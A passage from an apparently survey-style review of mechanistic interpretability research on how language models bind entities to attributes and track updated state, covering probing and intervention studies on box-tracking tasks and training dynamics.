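The other exception in Feng and Steinhardt's experiments probably has more to do with the test than with the model. Each prompt gives biographies of about one sentence for several named people and asks for one person's occupation. Replacing the activations at a name worked as in the other tasks. Replacing the activations for the attribute did not, but they replaced only those at the first token of the biography.

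The activation at the first token can't contain anything about the rest of the sentence. If a biography begins with "She", the activation at that token is unlikely to encode that she is a surgeon. The swap left almost all of the original biography in place, so the model's answer should hardly change whether or not it uses binding identifiers.

A fairer test would copy the whole biography from a prompt in which it describes somebody else. If the model then gave the new occupation for the original name, this would be evidence for an identifier that doesn't depend on the name, as it was for countries. The test wouldn't show which of the biography's tokens matter. In another model, Bogdan and Lindsey found early signs that the periods at the ends of sentences held information about a character more reliably than random tokens, and they used the periods in their main probing experiment.

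### One token, two characters

Under the binding identifier hypothesis, each token holds one word and one identifier. In a paper from April 2026, Bogdan and Lindsey tested whether a token can also hold information about a second entity. They wrote 10,000 prompts for Qwen3-32B, each describing eight characters with four sentences per character. Each character's sentences implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery. The researchers recorded the activation at each period in layer 45 of 64 and used it to try to predict the trait of every character introduced so far.

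An ordinary linear probe looks for a trait in the same directions every time. If the model represents "this character is brave" and "the previous character was brave" differently, one such probe can't read both well. Bogdan and Lindsey therefore trained several linear classifiers together, along with a router for each character that decides how much to use each classifier:

$$p_{e,t} = \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{e,t,k}\, W_k^\top h_t\Big), \qquad \alpha_{e,t} = \text{softmax}(R_e^\top h_t)$$

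Here $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $W_k$ is the $k$-th classifier, and $R_e$ is the router for character $e$. The router's weights $\alpha_{e,t,k}$ add up to one, and $p_{e,t}$ is the predicted probability of each trait. Bogdan and Lindsey call the classifiers slots. Each slot is a way of representing traits that the model can reuse for any character, whereas a slot in the variable-binding model holds one pair.

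Bogdan and Lindsey did not assign roles to the slots in advance. With $K = 4$, the routers came to use one slot for the character that the current sentence describes and another for the character just before. The weights of these two slots had a correlation of only 0.11, so they read from nearly orthogonal directions. Bogdan and Lindsey also compared which traits each slot treats as similar. The two patterns had a correlation of 0.34, which suggests that the prior-entity slot isn't just a rotated copy of the current-entity slot.

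| Number of slots | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all characters and tokens | 29.7% | 47.0% | 54.2% | 56.3% |

The size of the first jump makes sense. Pairing each of the eight characters with its own description and every later one gives 36 combinations, and in 8 of these the character is the one currently being described. A probe that read those 8 perfectly and guessed the rest would score about 27%. If it also read the previous character perfectly, it would score about 46%. Later slots mostly help with characters further back, especially the first, whose trait remains readable long after its description, while the other characters' traits fade much faster.

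The second slot produced a similar jump in Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In Qwen3-32B, the current-entity and prior-entity slots also appeared when the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. The roles of the remaining slots varied more across models and prompt types.

### When the model uses the prior-entity slot

A probe can read information that the model doesn't use, so Bogdan and Lindsey ran four intervention experiments of 200 trials each on short lists. In one, the list introduces Zed, Alice, Bob, Carol, David and Elaine in that order. The question is who came after Alice, and the answer is Bob. In the counterfactual, Alice and Carol swap places, so the answer is David.

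Researchers copied the activations at Bob's and David's sentences from the counterfactual prompt into the original. Those sentences have the same words in both prompts, but in the counterfactual Bob comes after Carol and David comes after Alice. The swap made "David" more likely and "Bob" less likely. The effect was larger when they copied only the keys, which determine where heads attend, than when they copied only the values. This fits a search, carried out at the end of the prompt, for a token marked "the previous character is Alice".

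Another experiment asked whether any neighboring characters have opposite traits. An ordinary swap would be hard to interpret here. Suppose Bob is cool and the counterfactual makes Alice uncool. The activations at "cool" in the counterfactual might already contain the conclusion that the two conflict, and the swap would transfer that conclusion along with Alice's trait.

Bogdan and Lindsey avoided this by adding a vector to the activation at Bob's trait:

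$$\Delta = \lambda\,\big(v^{\text{prior}}(\bar{x}_{\text{Bob}}) - v^{\text{prior}}(x_{\text{Alice}})\big)$$

The vector $v^{\text{prior}}(x)$ is the average activation at a character's trait when the previous character has trait $x$. Here $x_{\text{Alice}}$ is Alice's real trait, $\bar{x}_{\text{Bob}}$ is the opposite of Bob's trait, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The change should make the token represent the previous character as uncool without directly adding a conclusion about a conflict. Because the vectors are averages over many lists with random traits, the effects of particular conflicts should mostly cancel.

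Adding the vector to the inputs of the MLPs made the model more likely to report a conflict, and subtracting it made the model less likely to do so. Changing the keys and values did not have this effect. An MLP processes one token at a time, so it can compare two characters only if one token holds information about both. This is plausibly why the model copies Alice's trait to Bob's tokens.

The prior-entity slot did not help with direct questions. In one experiment, the original list had no tall character, and Alice was tall in the counterfactual. Copying Alice's sentence from the counterfactual made the model more likely to say that someone was tall, but copying Bob's sentence had almost no effect. The result was the same when the model had to name the tall character. When it had to recite the whole list, steering along the prior-entity directions did not change its answer.

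These results require only a small change to Feng and Steinhardt's hypothesis that only the word and its identifier affect the answer. It can still hold for questions about who has which attribute, even though the same activations contain another character's trait, but it does not hold for questions about order or conflict, which they did not test.

### Two statements that share an object

Bogdan and Lindsey then looked for a direct question that would require two bindings on one token. They gave the model sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." and had it complete statements such as "Bob is the one who prepares", for which the correct completion is "drinks".

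Each person is related to both objects, so the person alone doesn't identify the object. The verb alone doesn't either, since someone prepares the food and someone prepares the drinks. If the activation at "food" contained only a set of associated words, the set would be Alice, Bob, prepares and consumes, and the set at "drinks" would be the same. Fodor and Pylyshyn raised this problem about beliefs, but here it arises within a single vector. The model can avoid it in ordinary lists because each pair has its own tokens.

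Giving each combination of person and verb its own identifier would distinguish the four statements, but "food" would then need two identifiers, one for Alice preparing it and one for Bob consuming it. The grid of people and relations that Dai and colleagues found has the same problem, because "food" would have to occupy two cells.

Bogdan and Lindsey wrote 100 such pairs of sentences and asked all four questions about each. They had the models answer without reasoning first and counted only answers that named one of the two objects, so guessing would be right half the time.

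| Models | Performance |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Barely above guessing |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Often wrong |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro | Mostly right |

Only an accuracy clearly above 75% is evidence that a model has kept all four statements apart, because a model could reach 75% without storing both bindings. For example, a model that connects each object only with the nearest person and verb would record that Bob consumes food and Alice consumes drinks. It would get both questions about consuming right and half of the questions about preparing, which averages to 75%.

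Two controls used the same facts in easier forms. When each fact had its own sentence ("Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food."), most models were nearly perfect. They also did much better when the object came first, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob". In that order, the model can store "food" and "prepared" at Alice's name, and "food" and "consumed" at Bob's, so no token needs two bindings.

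The controls show that the models know the words and can handle four statements at once, but it is less clear that storage limits them. Sentences like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food" are much rarer than either control, and a model might misread the grammar by failing to connect "prepares" with an object four words later. Testing sentences with similarly unusual grammar but only one binding on each token would help separate the two explanations. Interventions would help more, but Bogdan and Lindsey did not run any on these sentences because the open models they had planned to study failed the task.

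Within each model family that Bogdan and Lindsey compared, the more capable model did better on these sentences. Claude Opus 4.5 outperformed Sonnet 4.5, and Gemini 3 Pro outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which both came out in November 2025, but there seem to be no published results for the newer models on these sentences.

Nobody has shown how the successful models do it. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that "food" might hold a separate direction for each combination, such as "Alice prepares", or might store each person-verb pair in its own slot. The model might instead store one binding at "food" and the other at the period after it, which would preserve the rule of one binding per token. Swapping the activation at "food" alone would help test this. If the model splits the bindings between the two tokens, the swap should change the answer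 about preparing or the answer about consuming, but not both.

A model that can reason before answering may not need any of these methods. It can rewrite the sentence as "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food," which gives each binding its own token, and then answer from the rewritten text.

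## What models do when bindings change

Bindings often change partway through a text, as when someone takes an object out of a box. The variable-binding model handles this easily by finding the slot and overwriting its content.

A transformer can't revise its activations at earlier tokens, because information flows only from left to right. If a prompt puts a jar in Box 2 and later has someone remove it, the later sentence cannot change the activation at the first "jar". The activation at the first "Box 2" also can't contain an object that arrives later, although *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) points out that it can hold an address which that object's token shares. *Lost with a Map* (2026) examined 304 points in dialogues where a detail changed. After the change, the old value was still readable at its own mention 87–90% of the time, and the new value was readable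 at its mention 89–94% of the time.

The model must therefore either write an updated state into later tokens or keep both versions and choose between them when the question comes.

### Answers that are out of date

Models' mistakes show that overwritten values can still influence their answers. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art: Pollock" and later "visual art: Basquiat", and asked for the latest value of each. Accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of updates, and the wrong answers were mostly overwritten values. More updates lowered accuracy even when the text length stayed the same, and telling the models to ignore earlier values barely helped.

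*When Context Changes* (2026) reports that 331 of 333 wrong answers were old values of the variable in the question. Models with about 70 billion parameters still made mistakes after 64 revisions, but they answered every matching 320-line prompt correctly when nothing was overwritten. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) compared 39 models and found that in all of them, earlier values interfered with later ones more than later values interfered with earlier ones.

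A program that overwrites its slots could not return an old value of the right variable, though it might return another variable's value. Errors in which a model returns an old value are therefore direct evidence against the prediction that new content replaces old. They are less informative about how a model finds the current value when it succeeds, as it usually does when there are few changes. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models*, tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B on short stories in which up to four objects move between four places, and both models were almost always right. With three objects, people who read the stories under a time limit gave the right place 65% of the time.

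### The box task

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, designed the task that later studies of the mechanism adapted. A prompt describes seven boxes with up to three objects each, then lists up to 12 operations, and the model must name everything in one box. This example shows three of the boxes:

| Text | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial description | apple | peach | clock, jar |
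| "Put the watch into Box 1." | apple | peach, watch | clock, jar |
| "Remove the jar from Box 2." | apple | peach, watch | clock |
| "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1." | empty | peach, watch, apple | clock |

If the prompt ends with "Box 1 contains the", the model should name the peach, the watch and the apple.

Kim and Schuster wanted a task without shortcuts because they doubted an earlier result. In 2021, Li, Nye and Andreas trained a probe that recovered the contents of about 75% of the beakers in a similar task with colored liquids. Kim and Schuster found that in 87.6% of the cases the beaker's contents had not changed or the beaker was empty at the end. In the remaining cases, the probe was right 3.1% of the time.

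A harder version of the task uses sentences like "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 6". This sentence names no objects, so a model can't answer a question about Box 6 by collecting the objects named alongside it. GPT-3.5 did better than a random baseline on this version, but its advantage shrank quickly as the number of operations grew. GPT-4 did considerably better than GPT-3.5.

### Looking for an updated state

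Tang and colleagues looked for an updated state in CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. They trained three sets of linear probes on the activation at the last token, with one probe for each of 100 possible objects:

- Global probes predict which of the seven boxes an object is in, or that it is in none.
- Local probes predict whether an object is in the box that the question asks about.
- Mention probes predict whether the prompt names an object at all.

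If the model kept a running record of every box, the global probes should succeed. In CodeLlama-13B, their accuracy on objects named in the prompt stayed below 0.3, compared with about 0.12 for guessing. The local probes reached almost 0.9, and the mention probes were also accurate. Tang and colleagues concluded that the model represents which objects have been mentioned but determines the contents of only the box in the question.

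The figure of 0.9 sounds better than it is. If a prompt names eight objects and one of them is in the box, a probe that always answers "absent" is right 88% of the time. Recall (the share of the box's objects that the probes found) and precision (the share of reported objects that were really there) are more informative. Tang and colleagues report both for local probes at the last token and for probes at the box's number within each operation, where a running record of that box might be:

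| Location in CodeLlama-13B | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 89% | 63% | 57% |
| Box number in the question | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Box number in each operation | 88% | 29% | 13% |

Accuracy is nearly identical at the last token and in the operations, but the other two columns show that the box's contents are much easier to read at the last token. This supports the view that the model assembles the contents after it has identified the relevant box.

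The model could still have applied the operations in order across layers at the last token. In that case, the box's earlier states should be readable in earlier layers than its final state. Tang and colleagues trained probes for each intermediate state and tested them on prompts the model answered correctly. The intermediate states were readable in about the same layers as the final state, but less accurately. We would expect this if the probes were only detecting objects the states share.

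Transformers can combine a series of changes across layers if researchers train them to do so. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, fine-tuned small models to predict the order of a few objects after up to 100 rearrangements. Some of these models seemed to merge neighboring rearrangements into one, then merge the results, so that the activation at step $t$ after layer $l$ covered the last $2^l$ steps:

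$$h_{t,l} = a_{t-2^l+1}\cdots a_t$$

Here each $a$ is one rearrangement. Other models first determined whether the series was equivalent to an odd or even number of swaps, then found the rest in a similar way. Li and colleagues found no sign that these models applied the changes one at a time, either.

Tang and colleagues suspect that their models behave differently because the box prompts name every object that moves, so a model can often answer without working out intermediate states.

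The results also call for caution because the models were poor at the task, and a model that does it well might keep a better internal record of the boxes' contents. The probing experiments used prompts without worked examples. With such prompts, CodeLlama-13B named exactly the right objects in at most 28.5% of cases for any number of relevant operations, even excluding empty boxes. Llama-3.1-70B reached 56.3% at best, but 91.3% after a single relevant operation when the prompt included two worked examples.

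### Adding an object

If a description places a peach in Box 1 and an operation then adds a watch, the model must retrieve the peach from the description and the watch from the operation to answer a question about the box. Tang and colleagues traced a circuit of the familiar kind for each object. The two circuits shared a fair number of attention heads at the last token but few at the earlier tokens, where the model links an object to its box.

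They then used a swap to find out what those circuits pass on. In this simplified pair of prompts, both questions are about Box 1:

| | Original | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| First object described | apple, in Box 1 | cake, in Box 3 |
| Second object described | jade, in Box 2 | orange, in Box 1 |
| First object added | map, to Box 3 | pear, to Box 1 |
| Second object added | photo, to Box 1 | pin, to Box 3 |

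In the counterfactual, the correct objects are the second in the description and the first in the operations. In the original, the jade and the map are in those positions, and neither is in Box 1. When Tang and colleagues copied the last token's activation at a middle layer from the counterfactual into the original, the model shifted towards the jade and the map. The activation must therefore have encoded one object's position in the description and the other's position in the operations.

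A small set of directions chosen to transfer the pointer to the described object transferred the pointer to the added object just as well. Directions chosen for the added object also worked for the described one. Adding an object therefore seems to add another pair to the list, which the model retrieves much as it retrieves the original pairs. The model doesn't need to change anything already stored about the box.

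When a prompt described someone adding an object to a box that already held one, CodeLlama-13B usually named either the original object or the added one, and it named both only 19% of the time. Tang and colleagues studied cases in which the first object the model named was correct, so their experiment explains how the model finds each object but not how it assembles a full answer.

### A tag for removed objects

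Removal is harder to study because success means a word does not appear. Tang and colleagues compared the model's score for an object with and without a sentence saying it was removed. In CodeLlama-13B, the extra sentence raised the scores of most objects in the prompt, but the removed object gained less than the others and so dropped in the ranking. It dropped most when the question was about its own box, but it also dropped when the question was about a different box, where the removal should have made no difference.

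To find the source of this effect, Tang and colleagues trained probes to classify each combination of box and object as absent, present or removed. The probes worked well at two tokens in the removal sentence, the object's name and the box's number, and somewhat better at the number. The researchers then erased the directions the probes used, in one layer at a time, and let the model answer.

Erasing the signals that mark an object as removed at the object's name in an early layer brought the object back into the answer without losing the other objects. Erasing them at the box's number did not bring it back, even when done in many layers at once. Reversing the signal for "removed" or strengthening the signal for "present" at the box's number also failed. Tang and colleagues concluded that the model uses a removal tag at the object's name and does not use the more readable signal at the box's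 number.

Word order explains why such a tag would apply everywhere. In "Remove the jar from Box 2", the name comes before the number, so the activation at "jar" can record that someone is removing a jar, but not from which box. Repeating the experiment with "From Box 2, remove the jar" would show whether the model makes a more specific tag when it can.

Tang and colleagues propose that when an object moves to a new box, the model places a removal tag at the object's name and a "present" tag at the new box's number. Erasing each tag had roughly the predicted effect. However, if the removal tag suppresses the object in every box, it should also suppress the object in the new one. The "present" tag must somehow outweigh the removal tag, and the experiments don't show how.

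It is also unclear how the removal tag reaches the last token. If this worked like a binding, the removal sentence might carry the removed object's place in the list. Tang and colleagues tested this by copying the activations of the whole removal sentence from a prompt that removed an object from a different place in the list. The answer changed as predicted in only about 15% of cases.

### Mistakes that the tag predicts

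In the standard task, each object occurs in only one box, so suppressing a removed object everywhere gives the right answer. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 prompts for each of three situations in which it would not:

- Wrong box: the hat is in Box 3, someone removes the hat from Box 0, and the question is about Box 3.
- Two of the same: Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill, someone removes the pill from Box 0, and the question is about Box 3.
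- Returned object: someone removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0, and the question is about Box 0.

In each case, the correct answer includes the object. The table shows how often the models left it out and how often erasing the tag in the best layer corrected those mistakes.

| Situation | Left out: CodeLlama-13B | Left out: Llama-3.1-70B | Repaired: CodeLlama-13B | Repaired: Llama-3.1-70B |
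|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong box | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Two of the same | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Returned object | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The two-pill case is the clearest confirmation. In the wrong-box case, a reader might reasonably suspect that the writer meant Box 3, so omitting the hat isn't always a sign of a faulty mechanism. CodeLlama-13B also omits objects for other reasons, as it did when someone merely added one. The repairs help identify the cause, because erasing the removal tag should not usually fix an omission that has an unrelated cause.

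The account fits less well when an object is removed and then returned. Llama-3.1-70B almost always included these objects, so the later sentence overcame any suppression the removal caused. Its 50% repair rate means little because it is based on about three mistakes (1% of 300 prompts). CodeLlama-13B made the predicted mistake, but erasing the tag repaired only a quarter of the cases. Tang and colleagues think this is because the model must also determine which operation came last.

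### Swapping the contents of two boxes

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied swaps that don't name the objects being swapped. They told the model that Box R contains the rabbit, Box S the sock and Box T the toy. They then told it to swap the items of Box R and Box S, and asked what Box R contains. They compared two ways the model could reach the answer, "sock".

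With a global update, the model works out the new arrangement as soon as it reads the swap. It stores that R now has the sock and S the rabbit, and later looks up R. With rebinding at retrieval, it leaves the original bindings alone and changes the binding identifier it searches for when the question comes. Oh and Demberg write a swap of pairs $i$ and $j$ as a remapping of identifiers:

$$\rho_{i,j}(i) = j, \qquad \rho_{i,j}(j) = i, \qquad \rho_{i,j}(k) = k \ \text{ for every other pair } k$$

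If we number the three pairs from 1, the swap is $\rho_{1,2}$. A question about each box then works as follows:

| Box in the question | Its identifier | After remapping | Object with that identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 2 | sock |
| S | 2 | 1 | rabbit |
| T | 3 | 3 | toy |

The two procedures always give the same answers, so Oh and Demberg used interchange interventions to distinguish them. In Gemma2-9B, information about the boxes affected the answer mainly through the swap sentence and the tokens after it. Information about the sock went directly from the word "sock" in the description to the end of the prompt in later layers. If the model had stored a new pair of R and sock at the swap sentence, we would expect information about the sock to pass through that sentence too.

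When the model was asked about each of the three boxes in turn, copying the activation at the period after the swap sentence from a counterfactual prompt affected the answer for only one box. Copying the activation at the last token had a larger and more consistent effect on all three answers.

The strong effect at the last token does little to distinguish the two accounts, because the answer has to pass through that token under either one. The weak effect at the period is evidence against a complete updated state stored in that token, but the model could have spread the state over the whole swap sentence, for instance by storing each box's new contents at that box's letter. Copying the activations of the entire sentence would be a better test.

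### The heads that redirect the search

Next, Oh and Demberg traced the attention heads involved. In Gemma2-9B, they kept 38 of the 672 heads and replaced the other heads' outputs with averages. They counted an answer as correct if the right object scored higher than the other candidates.

| Model | Whole model | Circuit | Random heads | Heads in circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 38 of 672 |
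| Gemma3-12B | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 83 of 768 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 42 of 672 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 40 of 1,024 |

Random heads did about as well as guessing among three objects. The circuit in Gemma2-9B usually chose the right object, but that object's average lead over the others was 2.76, compared with 8.87 in the whole model.

Within this circuit, 17 heads that Oh and Demberg call dereferencers appear to determine which position the model retrieves the answer from. Oh and Demberg tested this with a counterfactual in which Box S comes first and contains an egg, and Box R comes second and contains a tree. After the swap, Box R contains the egg, the first object in the list. They copied only the heads' attention weights at the last token into the original run, so the heads attended to the same positions as in the counterfactual but retrieved information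 from the original words there.

The score (logit) of "rabbit", the first object in the original list, rose by 6.79. In a control where the counterfactual changed the objects but not the order of the boxes, copying the attention weights raised the score of the counterfactual's answer, "egg", by only 0.26.

The rise for "rabbit" is good evidence that these heads help select the object. The control is a weaker test than it looks, because attention weights contain no words, so copying them could hardly have added "egg" to a prompt that doesn't mention it. The experiment also doesn't show what determines where the heads attend, because it copied the resulting attention weights.

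### Do the heads match identifiers?

To study how the dereferencers select a pair, Oh and Demberg adapted Feng and Steinhardt's mean interventions to these heads' queries and keys. They altered the query at the last token so that it would select another pair, altered the keys at the list's tokens, or did both. If the heads match identifiers, altering one side should redirect attention and altering both should restore it.

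The table gives the change in the logarithm of the ratio between attention to the other pair and attention to the original one.

| Model | Random direction | Queries altered | Keys altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | −0.28 | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 |
| Gemma3-12B | −0.12 | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 |
| Llama3.2-3B | −0.10 | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.17 | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 |

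Gemma2-9B behaved as the identifier account predicts. A change of 2.66 multiplies the ratio by about 14, and altering both sides cancelled the change. The answers fit this pattern less closely, because altering both sides still shifted the scores by 1.57 towards the wrong object. A random direction shifted them by 0.48.

In the Llama models, altering the keys redirected attention but altering the queries did not, and altering both did not restore the original attention. Oh and Demberg conclude that Gemma matches queries with keys, while Llama relies mainly on information in the keys. The evidence for this contrast comes mostly from Gemma2-9B, because the effects in Gemma3-12B are small. Altering the queries in Gemma3-12B changed which pair received the most attention in 4% of cases, compared with 8% for a random direction.

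The idea that keys alone could account for binding also has a difficulty. Adding a vector $\Delta$ to a key changes its match with a query $q$ by $q\cdot\Delta$, so it has an effect only if the query already has a component along $\Delta$. The Llama models' queries must therefore contain something that interacts with the altered keys. Averaging may have failed to isolate it, perhaps because it isn't a fixed direction for each identifier. Oh and Demberg acknowledge that their method would underestimate information stored nonlinearly.

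### Comparing the two accounts

Tang and colleagues and Oh and Demberg agree that the models leave the original bindings in place and handle changes mostly when they reach the question. They disagree about whether the models then use a tag that the change left on an object or a new route that it created from a box to an object.

The wording of the operations could explain the difference. "Remove the jar from Box 2" names an object that the model can tag, whereas the swap sentence names only boxes. Oh and Demberg's models showed little sign of an updated state even though the swap sentence doesn't name the objects that move. This seems to count against Tang and colleagues' suggestion that models don't keep an updated state because the prompts name every object that moves.

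Tang and colleagues' case against a running record depends mainly on probes that failed to find one. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* notes, about entity tokens, that an activation may help the model retrieve a value even when the value can't be decoded from it. The probes would also have failed if the record were spread over many tokens or stored in a form that linear probes miss. The evidence for the removal tag is stronger, because erasing the tag changed the model's answers and the tag predicted mistakes that didn't show up in the standard task. With probes alone, Tang and colleagues would have placed the tag at the box's number, where it was easiest to decode but where none of their interventions worked.

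Oh and Demberg rely on interventions throughout, in models that mostly answer correctly. But their prompts are much simpler, with only one swap that affects the answer. They repeated the tests of information flow with five boxes and an additional swap that served only as a distraction.

Two relevant swaps would be a harder test, because the model would have to remap identifiers in the right order. If the prompt swaps R with S and then S with T, Box T ends up with the rabbit. To find it by working back from the question, the model must undo the later swap first, which changes identifier 3 to 2, and then the earlier one, which changes 2 to 1. In the opposite order, $\rho_{1,2}$ leaves 3 unchanged and $\rho_{2,3}$ changes it to 2, which wrongly gives the sock. Collecting all the relevant sentences in parallel is not enough, because the object in Box T depends on the order of the swaps. The models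 that Li and colleagues trained avoid the problem by merging a series of rearrangements into one before applying it. An intervention on prompts with two swaps could show whether models trained on ordinary text do the same.

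## How training data and model size affect binding

Most of these experiments used models that were already trained, so the results show how a model binds but not why it learned to bind that way. Researchers have studied the causes by comparing pretrained models of different sizes and by training small models from scratch on data they control.

### Larger models

Feng and Steinhardt ran their mean interventions on Pythia and LLaMA models of several sizes, using lists of three pairs. They rotated all three identifiers instead of exchanging two. If each name takes the next name's identifier, and the last takes the first's, then Alice, the first name, should match the second country. Rotating the countries' identifiers instead should match her with the third. The model's answers followed these predictions more closely as model size increased, and only the larger models showed clear signs of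 identifiers.

Part of this trend may just reflect ability, since a model that can't tell who lives where has no correct binding for the intervention to rotate. Feng and Steinhardt speculated that large models from unrelated families might converge on the same representations. Two families are weak evidence for this, especially because both use rotary position encoding.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the positional mechanism also grew stronger with size in the Qwen models, from 3 to 72 billion parameters. They report no such trend for Gemma or Llama. In Enouen and Galhotra's later comparison, the group index accounted for less than half of the answers even in the largest Qwen model.

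In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) tested Pythia models at checkpoints saved during training. Each prompt listed six pairs, so random guessing would be right 17% of the time. In the models with 160 and 410 million parameters, a probe at the last token did little or no better than chance, even at the end of training. In the models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, it reached 65–71%. This looks more like a threshold than a steady improvement with size.

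The models' own answers were much worse than the probe's. After full training, the 1.4-billion and 6.9-billion models were each right only about 32% of the time. Ravulapalli and Chadha also tried to correct errors by pushing the activation towards a particular word:

| Training steps, Pythia-1.4B | Errors | Corrected by pushing towards the right word | Corrected by pushing towards the probe's choice |
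|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 |

By step 8,000, shifting the activations in the right direction could already correct most wrong answers, but the probe seldom supplied that direction. This suggests that the activations influenced the answer before they encoded a binding that a probe could read. However, the layers differed between checkpoints, and in the 6.9-billion-parameter model both kinds of correction kept improving throughout training.

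### Following chains of assignments

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters on short programs and nothing else. This is a shortened example:

```
b = 8
k = 3
q = b
m = k
z = q
#z:
```

The last line is a query for the value of z. To answer "8", the model must trace z to q, q to b, and b to 8. The lines about k and m are distractors. The real programs have 16 assignments, and the answer is one to four steps away.

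The model's accuracy rose in two jumps:

| Training steps | Accuracy | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | About 12% | Answers with a digit, more or less at random |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | Favors the number on the first or second line |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | Rises to over 99.9% | Follows the chain |

The shortcut in the middle phase works because Wu and colleagues extended longer chains more often than shorter ones when generating the programs, and long chains tend to start near the top. Five more training runs with different random seeds went through the same three phases.

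To trace the final mechanism, they changed the number at the start of the chain in a counterfactual program and copied activations from it one location at a time. In the example, the value passes from "8" to the "b" in the third line, then to the "q" in the fifth, and finally to the question. Attention heads in layers 6 to 9 account for most of this transfer. One head in layer 8 takes part in the second and third steps, which suggests the model reuses the same operation.

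At the token to the right of each equals sign, ten directions predicted a number, and another 26 predicted the variable on the left of the same line. Swapping only the number directions changed the answer as predicted in 92.17% of cases, and swapping only the variable directions did so in 87.08%.

So the model keeps values and variable names separate, as the variable-binding model requires. Leaving 10% of variable-number combinations out of training had little effect on its accuracy. But the mark attached to a value seems to be the variable's name, so this is closer to Gur-Arieh and colleagues' lexical mechanism than to an abstract identifier. There were only 26 names, all seen in training, so the model didn't need a mark that would work with new ones.

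The model also continued to use its shortcut in some cases. When the answer was on the first line, the number often moved directly to the end of the program in an early layer, without passing along the chain. This made no visible difference on programs of the usual length. But when Wu and colleagues varied the length from 2 to 25 lines, accuracy on programs with the answer on the first line dropped sharply below 14 lines and above 17. Accuracy stayed high when the answer was on a later line.

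Accuracy also stayed high on chains of up to 13 steps, as long as the answer was not near the top of the program. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence of a systematic method. However, the steps they traced each take about one layer and start around layer 6 of 12, which leaves too few layers for 13 steps. The model may combine steps, or the test may be easier than it looks. If these programs still had 16 assignments, a chain of 13 would leave only three other lines, so the model would have few wrong numbers to choose from.

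### Why binding might come late

Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, propose that common surface patterns hold back the learning of bindings. Suppose that a head should attend to the token where a variable got its value. Let $s$ be that token's attention score, $a$ its attention weight and $\mathcal{L}$ the training loss. Then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s} = a\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} - \sum_k a_k \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_k}\right)$$

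where the sum runs over all the tokens the head can attend to. The signal that would teach the head to raise $s$ is proportional to $a$. If the head has already learned to attend to an equals sign whose score is 5 points higher, $a$ is at most about $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, and the signal is correspondingly weak. Once attention to the equals sign declines, the signal grows and learning speeds up, which could produce a sudden jump.

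In a small transformer trained on code, blocking the gradients from symbols and keywords made the model learn bindings sooner, and so did removing these tokens from the data. Both results support the proposal. Adding noise to the gradients from variables slowed learning, but most other theories would predict that too. The proposal also doesn't quite match the middle phase of training that Wu and colleagues described, in which the model favored certain lines rather than punctuation.

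Zhao and Du found that after about 20,000 training steps, Pythia-160M's weight updates pointed increasingly towards linking a variable's use to its source. Yet Ravulapalli and Chadha couldn't reliably read bindings from a model of this size even at the end of training. The two studies used different tasks, but updates in the right direction may not be enough for such a small model to learn to bind.

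### When words give away the answer

Wu and colleagues report that in early experiments with fewer or shorter distracting chains, models solved the task without tracking variables. Li and Webb systematically varied the training data to see when this happens. Their binding task uses the five-token sequences described earlier, such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", but with arbitrary tokens and a new pairing each time. They trained their main model, which has the same configuration as GPT-2 Small, on five million sequences.

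Their measure is the flip rate, the share of prompts for which the model gives the other pair's attribute after the intervention described earlier. That intervention subtracts the average activation for questions about one pair and adds the average for the other. A high flip rate on new entities means the same change works regardless of the words, as expected if the model uses a content-independent identifier.

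| Training condition | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Any token can be an entity or an attribute | 100% |
| Each token is always an entity or always an attribute | 44% |
| Only five different tokens | 23% |
| Network without attention, varied data | 100% |

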